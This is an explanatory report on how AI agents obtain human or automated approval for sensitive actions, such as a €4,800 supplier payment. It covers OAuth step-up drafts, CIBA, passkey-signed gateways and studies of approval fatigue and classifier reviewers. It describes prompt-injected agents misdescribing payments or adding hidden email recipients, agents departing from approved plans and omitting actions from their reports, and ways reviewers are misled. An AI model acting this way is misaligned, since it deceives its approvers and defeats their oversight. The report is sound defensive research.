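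Two later drafts focus on describing a single action. Both use Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that replaces a short scope name with structured details such as an amount and a payee. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026) defines the error `insufficient_authorization`. The service builds the details of the required permission from the request it refused, and the client copies them into a request for a new token. The draft's payment example specifies €100 and the recipient's account number. The OAuth working group adopted this proposal in August 2026, and Zehavi had reported interest from MCP, Raiffeisen Bank and a Norwegian healthcare login service.

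*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) is aimed specifically at agents, though its definition of an agent includes other automated workflows. In its design, the service signs a challenge that describes the operation and why it needs approval. The agent passes the challenge to a client, which sends it to the authorization server. The authorization server decides who has to approve, gets the approval and issues a token for that operation only. The paper is an individual draft, presented to the working group in July and due to expire on 27 December 2026.

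*OAuth Client Challenge Protocol* (Kahrer, 2026) addresses the case where no person is available. The authorization server asks the client for further proof, such as an attestation of its software, before it issues a more powerful token. Kahrer's announcement compares this to "MFA for clients", or multi-factor authentication for programs. The protocol loosely resembles proof-carrying authorization, in which a caller must construct a formal proof that the policy permits its request. The individual draft's expiry date is 20 November 2026.

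The IETF draft *Agent Native Authorization* (2026) is the proposal most explicitly about AI agents. It requires an agent that reaches a sensitive operation to pause, show its user a structured challenge and obtain a token before continuing. This version of the draft was due to expire on 5 October 2026.

Challenges designed for agents exist only as drafts. One difficulty is the number of drafts. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the OAuth group in June that he had found 32 on agents and delegation from the previous six months, more than he could process even with an AI model's help. Another participant complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem.

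### What each message can ask for

In the table, "possible" means that the authorization server may obtain the proof but the message has no standard way to insist on it.

| Message | Fresh login | Wider scope | Named claim | Owner's consent | Proof about this one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `insufficient_user_authentication` (RFC 9470) | Yes | Optional | No | Possible | No |
| `insufficient_scope` (RFC 6750, MCP) | Possible | Yes | No | Possible | No |
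| `need_info` and `request_submitted` (UMA) | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the service registers the action as a resource |
| Interaction and continuation (GNAP) | Possible | Yes | No | Yes | If the request describes the action |
| `insufficient_authorization` (Zehavi) | Possible | No | No | Possible | Yes |
| `transaction_authorization_required` (Rosomakho and colleagues) | Possible | No | No | Possible | Yes |
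| Client challenge (Kahrer) | No | No | Yes | No | If the requested proof covers the action |

Although the transaction challenge exists to obtain approval, its entry for consent is cautious because the approval may not come from a person. Rosomakho and colleagues let the authorization server choose the approving party, and it can choose an automated policy. A service that wants the finance manager herself to decide has to arrange this with the authorization server in advance.

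### The agent as messenger

All of these messages reach the agent's side first, and an agent that accepts a forged invoice as real may describe the payment as routine. Rosomakho and colleagues therefore require the agent to pass on the signed challenge unchanged. The client and the authorization server both check the signature, and neither may rely on the agent's description when showing the request to a person or deciding whether to approve it.

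Zehavi's message is unsigned, so a faulty client could alter the details before anyone saw them. The service guards against this by comparing the details in the new token with the payment. If the finance manager had approved €4,800 to the old account, the token would not cover a payment to the new one.

That comparison works only for details the challenge includes. The sample payment in Rosomakho and colleagues' draft contains an amount and the recipient's name, "Example Ltd", but not the recipient's account number. If the challenge used the same fields, the finance manager would see €4,800 for a supplier she knows, but not the account number, which is the one suspicious detail. The payment service should include the account number and use the signed "reason" field to explain that the supplier has never used that account before. Even then, the signature would prove only that the description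 came from the payment service. The challenge could accurately describe a payment based on a forged invoice.

### Unwanted prompts and revealed policies

A malicious service could send challenges to wear down an approver or to obtain permissions it doesn't need. Under the transaction draft, the authorization server rejects challenges from services it doesn't recognise, and the client can let the user decline before anything is sent to the authorization server. A service must not send such a challenge unless the agent has signalled support for it or the client is already known to support it. None of these rules limits how often a recognised service can send challenges. A client could add its own limit for each service, which would interrupt the approver less often but might delay some genuine requests.

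An MCP server can demand any scope, and the client must treat the scopes it lists as required for the current operation. Each token specifies the server it is for, and other servers must reject it, which limits the damage from excessive scope demands.

A detailed challenge can also reveal too much. If the payment service replied that payments above €500 to new accounts need approval, an agent trying to finish its task might try to stay below that threshold. The service only needs to reply that this payment needs approval. Zehavi advises services to leave out sensitive data or replace it with an opaque label such as "account_1a". But the draft also allows a service to include a risk profile to guide the authorization server, and the client can read that too. The finance manager also can't check "account_1a" against a supplier's letterhead, so the authorization server would have to look up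 the real number and show it to her.

### Loops and leftover permissions

Some clients can't meet a demand. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the tool offered no way to grant a missing scope during a session, so the user had to log out completely and give consent again. Other clients may request tokens repeatedly without success.

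Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should retry only a few times and keep track of their attempts. Zehavi recommends that the client try once with a token it already holds, try once with a new token, and then report an error to the user or the calling application. The service can attach a short reference to each demand, and if the client receives the same reference again after obtaining a new token, it must stop. These limits apply to the client's code. They don't stop a language model from looking for another tool that would make the same payment, so the service has to enforce its refusal however the payment is requested.

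The opposite problem is a permission that outlasts its purpose. An MCP client combines new scopes with old ones, so once it has obtained the scope for paying new accounts, it will include that scope the next time it asks for more. The agent could end the week with every permission that any one of its tasks had required. A short token lifetime helps only until the client renews the token with the same scopes.

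Rosomakho and colleagues avoid this by tying each token to one transaction. Their sample token lasts 120 seconds, and they recommend that services accept a token only once if the action has a high impact or repeating it would have a further effect, as with a payment. The authorization server may narrow the permission in the challenge but not widen it. Zehavi's draft permits single-use tokens but also allows reuse. For example, a token for recurring debits of up to $100 can cover a later debit of $80, so the principal doesn't have to approve the same subscription every month. For the €4,800 invoice, the payment service should require a single-use token, since a reusable one might let the agent pay the same invoice twice.

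## Asking the human principal: the approval channel

Whichever message the payment service sends, someone may have to decide whether to approve the €4,800 payment, and the obvious person is the finance manager. Many agent systems already ask people for approval. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems did so in some form.

Asking for approval helps only if the right person answers and the answer covers the action that follows. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in attacking agents. An agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, then asked again. Both confirmations came from the stranger who had requested the reset, in the same conversation.

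### Linking an approval to a payment

European payment law addresses the second half of the problem by tying approval to a specific payment. Banks must often ask for two independent proofs of identity before a remote payment, and the second is typically a one-time code. Article 5 of Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, requires the bank to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for that amount and payee, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it for a different payment. The regulation calls this dynamic linking.

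The consolidated text of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* includes amendments from 2022 and 2023, and Kodathala and colleagues still treated dynamic linking as the current rule in October 2026. The regulation does not prescribe a technology, and according to the European Banking Authority, the payer's device does not even have to compute the code.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Someone asked the European Banking Authority how this could work for a file with thousands of account numbers. A computer can easily link a code to all of them, but no finance manager will read them all. For the €4,800 invoice, "payee" must also mean the account, not just the supplier's name.

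### Reaching the person on another device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a program ask for someone's approval on a separate device, usually a phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) was written for cases such as a bank teller authenticating a customer at the counter. The login software company Auth0 now recommends the protocol for agents (*Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*).

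In the invoice case, the agent's application sends the authorization server a request that identifies the finance manager, for example by her email address. The server replies at once with a reference and an expiry time (two minutes in the specification's example). It then contacts her phone, where she logs in and approves or refuses. The application can check for the result or wait for the server to send it. If she approves, the application receives an access token and the reference stops working. None of this passes through a browser that the agent might control.

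The text on her phone is a weaker point. The request can include a `binding_message`, which appears on both devices so the user can see that they belong to the same transaction. Fernandez and colleagues recommend something short, such as a random code, and give "W4SCT" as an example. A customer at a bank counter can compare that code with the teller's screen, but the finance manager probably isn't looking at a screen when her agent sends a request. In Auth0's sample code, the agent's application instead uses the field to ask about the action, but the protocol can't check that the question matches the action.

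*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) explicitly allows a CIBA request to carry the structured details that the newer drafts also use. Its sample payment includes an amount of €123.50, the name "Merchant A" and an account number. The authorization server asks the user to consent to these details and makes them available to the payment service along with the token. The payment service can then refuse any payment that differs from them, so an attacker gains little from a false description.

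The combination still lacks some useful properties. The sample token lasts an hour, and the payment service has to make sure nobody uses it twice. The authorization server also issues the token, so an auditor checking whether the finance manager had approved the payment would have to trust that server's records.

CIBA has an optional defence against unwanted prompts, a secret "user code" that the user gives to the application before each request. The application must not store the code. This works when a customer is on the phone with a bank, but an agent that processes invoices overnight would have nobody to ask for the code.

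### Signing the action with a passkey

A passkey can provide the missing signature. It consists of two cryptographic keys, a private one that stays on the user's device and a public one that the service keeps. When the user logs in, the service sends a challenge, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. Anyone with the public key can check the signature.

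The challenge is normally a random number, but it can also include a digest of an action. A digest is a short string that a program computes from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different digest. A program could compute a digest of all the details of the €4,800 payment, including the account number, and put it in the challenge. The finance manager's signature would then cover only that payment.

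The phone and the service have to write the payment in exactly the same format. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SUDP* that an ambiguous format can defeat the scheme however strong the digest function is. Two different payments might produce the same text, or one payment might produce different digests on the phone and at the service.

A passkey also has no display. The device signs the challenge without showing its contents, so the finance manager sees only what the web page shows her. Her signature proves that her device signed this payment, but it doesn't prove that she saw the account number unless the page displayed it correctly.

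### Seven properties of an approval

Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties an approval needs to count as a second factor for an agent's action. The last column applies them to the invoice.

| Property | Requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the agent | The agent cannot read, forge or answer the approval | The agent answers a question meant for the finance manager |
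| Effect binding | The approval covers the exact action and all its arguments | She approves the old account and the service pays the new one |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and works once | The service pays the invoice twice |
| Trusted rendering | Code outside the agent's control builds the display from the request | She reads "usual monthly invoice" and never sees the account number |
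| Third-party verification | Anyone with her public key can check what her device signed | An auditor has only an unsigned database entry |
| Limited scope | A standing approval covers only what its signed terms allow | The agent uses her approval for one supplier to pay another |
| Flood resistance | The service limits how many requests reach her | She receives 20 prompts and approves a bad one |

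In a UT Austin lecture on authorization for agents, the sample approval expires after 15 minutes and works only once. The lecture recommends that the software also confirm, just before acting, that the conditions the person reviewed still hold, and that it stop and ask again if they have changed. In the invoice case, a colleague might have paid the supplier by hand while the prompt was waiting on the finance manager's phone.

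### A gateway with all seven properties

Kodathala and colleagues built their gateway as a reference design to compare with simpler kinds of approval. It keeps the payment credentials and runs on a different computer from the agent. The invoice would pass through it as follows:

1. The agent asks the gateway to pay €4,800 into the new account. It can add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway converts the request into a standard description, which includes the tool, the amount and every account, and computes a digest. It refuses requests with arguments it does not recognise or with more than one amount.
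3. The account is new, so the policy requires approval. The gateway stores the description and gives the agent a reference number. The agent receives neither the text of the prompt nor the challenge for the passkey.
4. The finance manager opens a page that comes directly from the gateway to her phone. It shows a card, built from the stored description, that names the recipient account in its title. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box with the label "untrusted".
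5. She approves, and her passkey signs a challenge containing the digest, the reference number and a one-time value.
6. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
7. The agent comes back with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and makes the payment from its own stored description. If the agent has sent different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

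The approval card makes invisible characters visible, marks values it has shortened, and separates argument names chosen by the agent from the card's own labels. Two different actions always produce different cards.

The finance manager can also tick "allow similar" to create a standing approval, which she also signs with her passkey. The amount can vary up to a cap, but the recipient and account are fixed. The approval covers one tool in one session, has an expiry time, and limits the number of uses and the total amount. She could use it for several invoices from one supplier in the same payment run, but it would no longer be valid for next month's bill.

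Two other controls protect the channel. To register her first passkey, she needs a one-time token delivered outside the agent's reach, so the agent can't register one in her name. The gateway shows one prompt at a time per session, allows at most three pending prompts per person, and locks out a requester after three refusals. The computing time is negligible, at about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and about the same to check an approval.

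### What the proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that proves statements about security protocols or finds counterexamples. In their model, the agent is completely hostile, chooses every request, writes every explanation, and sees every signature.

Tamarin proved that the gateway carries out an action only if the person approved that action beforehand, and at most once per approval. It also proved that a third party who has just the public key accepts a record only if the matching device signed it. These results hold for any number of sessions. The researchers tested 53 statements in total, including some they expected to be false, and all came out as expected.

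The claim that the person approved the action depends on three hypotheses:

- The person decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the person can register their first passkey.
- The page is honest, so the card shows the same action that the device signs.

When the researchers dropped any one of these, Tamarin found a counterexample. For instance, if the approver relies on the explanation, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice". The finance manager's device would then produce a valid signature over the digest of the real payment, although she had agreed to a different payment.

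The simpler designs failed in predictable ways. An approval for a whole session could not prove which action the person had approved. When the agent wrote the card, the signature was correct but did not prove that the person had approved the signed action.

The model does not cover the free text that a standing approval may leave open. It also assumes the first hypothesis, but a protocol proof cannot show whether people really ignore the agent's explanation.

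### Binding and rendering, measured

The experiments separate the effect of binding from the effect of the display. Kodathala and colleagues tested four ways an approval can go wrong after a person gives it: the arguments change, the approval is reused, a standing approval is applied to a new recipient, or a file link's target changes. Each attack succeeded every time when the approval covered only a run or a session, and none succeeded against the gateway.

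Binding doesn't help if the person is misled before approving. The researchers tested this on 609 pairs of agent tasks and prompt injections from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent requested the injected action but claimed to be doing the user's task. When the approval prompt showed text written by the agent, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%). When it showed a card built from the request itself, they succeeded 3% of the time (0% to 11%), and all of those were actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval.

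The approver in this test was a program that compared what it saw with the user's task. Kodathala and colleagues call it better than any person, so the 3% is a best case. They also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is visible. For that approver, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with or without the card. Removing the explanation from the card reduced this to 5%. A cautious company might therefore leave the explanation out, but the finance manager would then not see an honest agent's reason for the payment.

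How much of the action the card shows also matters. The researchers tried a card with only the payee and the amount, the two details that European law requires for payments. A simulated approver who sometimes overlooks differences let through 20% of attacks with this card and 6% with the full one, even though the agent described its actions honestly. Because the rule was written for payments, it doesn't cover an email's subject, body or any extra recipient.

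Legitimate work did not suffer in these simulations. Agents completed all 97 benign tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task.

### The second device and floods of requests

The separate phone added no measurable benefit when Kodathala and colleagues compared it with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a signature. The results were the same for every AgentDojo test and for 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed because the version on the computer had no standing approvals.

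This was almost inevitable, because the simulated attackers controlled the agent but never the computer's display. If an attacker controls the whole computer, a confirmation there is worthless, but one on a phone may still be reliable. The phone also holds the passkey that makes the approval verifiable. The researchers conclude that phone approval is worthwhile when the agent's computer might be compromised or when someone may later have to prove that the approval took place.

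With the simulated approver who usually reads the card, standing approvals cut the success rate of recipient-switching attacks from 20% to zero. With one who approves 30% of cards unread, they raised it from 30% to 70%, because a single careless approval also covered later payments.

Without limits on requests, a compromised agent that kept asking for approval always got it eventually. With limits, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, because each request they allowed was another chance for the approver to make a mistake.

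Suppose the finance manager approves one bad request in five. If the agent gets three independent tries, the probability that she approves at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The expected-cost rule should therefore use 0.49 for f when an agent can ask three times, rather than her single-prompt error rate of 0.2. A stricter lockout would lower this probability, but it would also stop an honest agent sooner.

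### Ten agent runtimes

Few developers build their own gateway. Most use a runtime, a software library that runs the agent and pauses it when a person has to approve something. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes. Two had both a general way to ask a person and a dedicated approval function, with a row for each, so the audit has twelve rows. The table counts only the rows where the researchers could measure the property by running the software.

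| Property | Rows measured | Present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect binding | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Single use | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Flood resistance within one run | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval function for code and the Model Context Protocol's Python library had effect binding. Google's ADK had it unless something could write to its session store. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI's approval function, a component other than the approver could change the action after approval, though the researchers rated the gap in CrewAI as minor.

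In the five rows with partial single use, an approval worked once in normal operation but could work again if the system restored an earlier state of the run. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals, and nothing limited the number.

The researchers judge from the programming interfaces that none of the runtimes produces an approval record that a third party could verify. Most store the approval as an unsigned flag. The researchers also assume, without testing it, that approval code running inside the agent's process lacks independence. These judgments apply to default behaviour, and a developer can add several of the missing properties, for example by giving each approval an expiry and a one-time value. New versions may also change the results.

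Developers have found similar gaps in their own software. *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (August 2026), a design record in the documentation of TYPO3, a system for managing websites, describes two of them. If the software failed to save an approval, it logged a warning and carried out the action anyway, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it. Also, one of the software's interfaces checked that the approval matched the reviewed version, but another did not.

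A standard record might help outsiders check approvals. The IETF Internet-Draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes one that is tied to a single action and can be verified without relying on the agent's operator or runtime.

### Questions through the Model Context Protocol

MCP has its own way for a server to ask the user for more information in the middle of a task, called elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* describes two modes. In form mode, the client shows the user a form and returns the answers to the server. In URL mode, the user opens a web page outside the client, for example to make a payment. The July 2026 version of the protocol keeps both modes, and according to the hosting company Vercel, which one is used depends on how sensitive the data is.

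The sensitivity of an answer is a poor guide to whether a form should collect an approval. A form passes through the client, so a payment service that asks "Pay this invoice?" can't tell whether the finance manager or a program answered "yes". A developer who considers only sensitivity might reasonably use a form, because the "yes" is not secret.

Form mode also lacks trusted rendering. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the MCP library forwarded the server's message unchanged, including hidden characters. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, because the protocol does not require the message to describe the action. The library passed the audit's test of effect binding only because the arguments stay on the server, where the client can't change them.

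URL mode suits approvals better. The payment service could send the finance manager a link to its own page, show her the account number there and ask for her passkey. The Model Context Protocol proposal for this mode specifies that the client's token does not change, so the payment service would have to record the approval itself, with the pending payment.

The agent must also have no access to the page. The Agent Client Protocol, which adapts its rules for such links from MCP's, requires the client to show the user the full address and ask for consent before opening it. The client must then open the page where the language model can't inspect it or see what the user types.

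### Two similar designs

The design of Yu and colleagues resembles the gateway, but its main purpose is to prevent an agent that holds a password or key from using it again for something else. They give the credential to a "custodian", a separate program that stores it in encrypted form. When the finance manager approves a payment, her passkey both signs a digest of the payment together with a one-time value and produces the key that the custodian needs to decrypt the credential. Someone who stole the custodian's data could not make a payment without her device.

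She can set an expiry time and a number of uses, from one to unlimited. A standing approval weakens the protection because the custodian must be able to decrypt the credential without her while the approval lasts. The credential is also readable in the custodian's memory during each use, unless special hardware protects it.

Yu and colleagues have written proofs for their protocol, but leave computer-checked proofs and tests of the burden on approvers to future work. The proofs assume that the description of the operation is complete, that the approver's device shows it faithfully and that the custodian carries out exactly the operation described. In their test, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to a call, not counting the time a person needs to decide.

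Microsoft's design, ADR 0030, is part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that enforces policies on what agents do. Microsoft (2026) presents the toolkit as a companion to its framework for building agents. The company accepted the design in June 2026, and Kodathala and colleagues found it the strongest of the outside designs they tested. The design binds each approval to a digest of the whole action, uses up the approval when the action runs, and refuses the action if any check fails. Output from a language model can't replace a human approval. Google's signed payment mandates did similarly well on binding.

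ADR 0030 does not include a signature from the approver, and it leaves the display, the separate device and the flood limits to the application that uses it. In the test, the software accepted 50 pending requests.

| Property | CIBA with rich authorization requests | Yu and colleagues | ADR 0030 | Kodathala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the agent | Yes, if the agent cannot use the phone | Yes, if the agent cannot use the passkey | Left to the application | Yes, if the agent cannot use the phone |
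| Effect binding | Yes, if the service checks the details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single use | The request reference, but not necessarily the token | Yes, if the approver chooses it | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted rendering | Left to the authorization server | Assumed | Left to the application | Yes, if the page is honest |
| Approver's signature | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flood resistance | Optional user code | Not specified | Left to the application | Limits, with partial success |

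A company that already uses CIBA could get most of what it needs by adding structured payment details, making tokens single-use and showing the account number on the phone. It would still lack the finance manager's own signature, which matters mainly if she and the company later disagree about what she approved.

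## How often people and models catch a wrong action

A signed approval of the exact payment helps only if the finance manager would have refused a wrong one. The proofs and simulations behind approval gateways have to assume how attentive she is. Several 2026 studies measured attentiveness directly, in people and in the language models that now approve many actions in their place.

### One dangerous command among many

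The largest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They answered permission prompts as they worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if approved.

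The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but some of the drop may be because people who click quickly could reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

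The early figure is more worrying because the testers missed 83% of dangerous commands while they were still fresh, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect and gets worse. On this evidence, showing fewer prompts would raise the share of dangerous commands caught by about 12 percentage points at most. In the earlier cost example, a challenge was worth using only if it passed good requests at least 5 percentage points more often than bad ones. After 50 prompts, the testers would barely have met that threshold even if they had approved every harmless command.

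Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that the study favours. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. This would lower the human catch rate but not the classifier's, so the gap may be smaller in real work. Anthropic also doesn't report a refusal rate for the harmless prompts in the same sessions.

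### Approval rates in everyday use

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were fine, so this figure does not prove that users are careless. When the agent presents a plan before starting work, users reject 39% of plans. People evidently engage more with a plan than with a single command, but they often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch dangerous actions.

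Fatigue is easier to see in people's settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules permitted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. People probably understate their own carelessness, so the true figures may be worse.

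Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since they may reflect tiredness or a deadline. If the finance manager has quickly approved forty invoices from a supplier, a system that learns from past approvals shouldn't infer that she would accept a new bank account for the forty-first.

Fatigue also appears in accounts of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide sensibly. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. People tend to publish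 reports when something goes wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often review fails.

### People without software backgrounds

Coders may be more used to clicking through prompts than most people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The participant's instructions required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach that the assistant added itself, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

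One group, which approved or refused every action, let through 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreach. The earlier cost example uses these pass rates for the weaker of its two useful challenges.

The 40.3% includes approvals that may not have been mistakes, because Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, even when the participant was happy to allow it. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have welcomed. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Without the airport call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%.

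A second group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. In this group, 60% of the overreach still went ahead. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw.

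It is unclear why they approved so much. The prompts reached only people who had not already chosen "never", who may have been more permissive to begin with. The difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The clearest missed opportunity was private information, where "never" would have blocked two kinds of overreach without blocking any required action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants felt about equally in control in every group.

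In a third group, a language model let some actions run and referred the others to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions and only three of the 11 required ones. The participants then approved 46.1% of the overreach. Refusing everything the model referred would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three required actions. This result comes from one model's decisions about 18 scripted actions, but it shows how a person with the final say can approve overreach that a model has correctly flagged.

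### How an automated approver works

The classifier that outperformed the testers is a language model acting as the approver. In March 2026, Anthropic described an early version, which handled an action in four steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. Edits inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast first stage. The model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
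3. If the first stage blocks the action, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before the final decision.
4. A refusal goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a person.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. It compares each action with more than twenty rules about matters such as destroying data, weakening security or sending information outside the organisation. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. It is strict by default and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised.

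Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common bad requests are. If a bad action loses 1,000 and blocking a good one loses 20, as assumed earlier, using both stages is cheaper when fewer than about 1.5% of requests are bad. For a €4,800 payment, the limit drops to about 0.3%. The share of bad requests is presumably well below 0.3% for most coding commands but may be above it for emailed changes of bank details, so a payment service might do better with the stricter first stage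 alone.

The 17% comes from a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A classifier could make the same mistake with "Pay this week's invoices". Without access to the email, it also couldn't tell whether the account number came from it or from the company's own records.

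Anthropic has since improved the classifier using attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some that the classifier missed. After the update, the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared.

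OpenAI uses a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, while a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. In an illustrative internal sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. The agent found another way in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

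The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer offers no guarantee, because testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also isn't designed to stop an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, since that agent could make its request look harmless.

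### The same models with better evidence

A model's performance as an approver depends heavily on what it reads. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. Each model judged every request four times in each of three forms: the agent's description alone, the gateway's trusted card with the agent's explanation, and the card alone.

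The models caught 30% of attacks when given the description and 98% when given the card with the explanation. They refused none of the harmless requests with the description and 16% with the card. Every model caught more attacks with the card, including the weakest, which rose from 13% to 90%.

In one attack, the user wanted to email a report to their boss, and a compromised agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email based on the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient. They all refused it when shown the card, which named both recipients. A more intelligent model could not have detected the attack from the description alone, because the evidence was missing. One attack and one harmless request had identical descriptions.

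The 16% refusal rate for harmless cards is probably an overestimate. To keep real content out of the test, the researchers filled messages with placeholder text, and the models objected to that text in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless cards. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the high catch rate, because it would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss. The models had the most trouble with attacks that changed a visible detail to something plausible, such as a new account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice. They caught 88% of these.

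Model approvers are cheap. The experiment produced 6,120 decisions, and the charges came to $8.48, or about 0.14 cents per decision.

### Approving plans and consequences

If people check plans more carefully than commands, one remedy is to ask them to approve the plan. The finance manager could approve a list of twelve invoices each morning instead of answering twelve prompts.

But an agent may not follow the plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared stated plans with recorded actions in 2,646 real coding sessions and found that agents abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps on average. Reading the final reports doesn't make up for this, because they mentioned only about 9% of the actions the agents had taken.

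In the same sessions, departing from the plan did not predict whether the developer later had to correct the agent's work, perhaps because agents often learn something halfway through that makes the plan obsolete. A rule that stopped the agent at every departure would therefore produce many pointless prompts. A payment service could instead hold the agent only to the approved payees, accounts and amounts, and let it change the order of its work. Plan approval would then also bring the changed account to the finance manager's attention, provided the list showed account numbers.

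Another option is to show what an action would accomplish, given everything that came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

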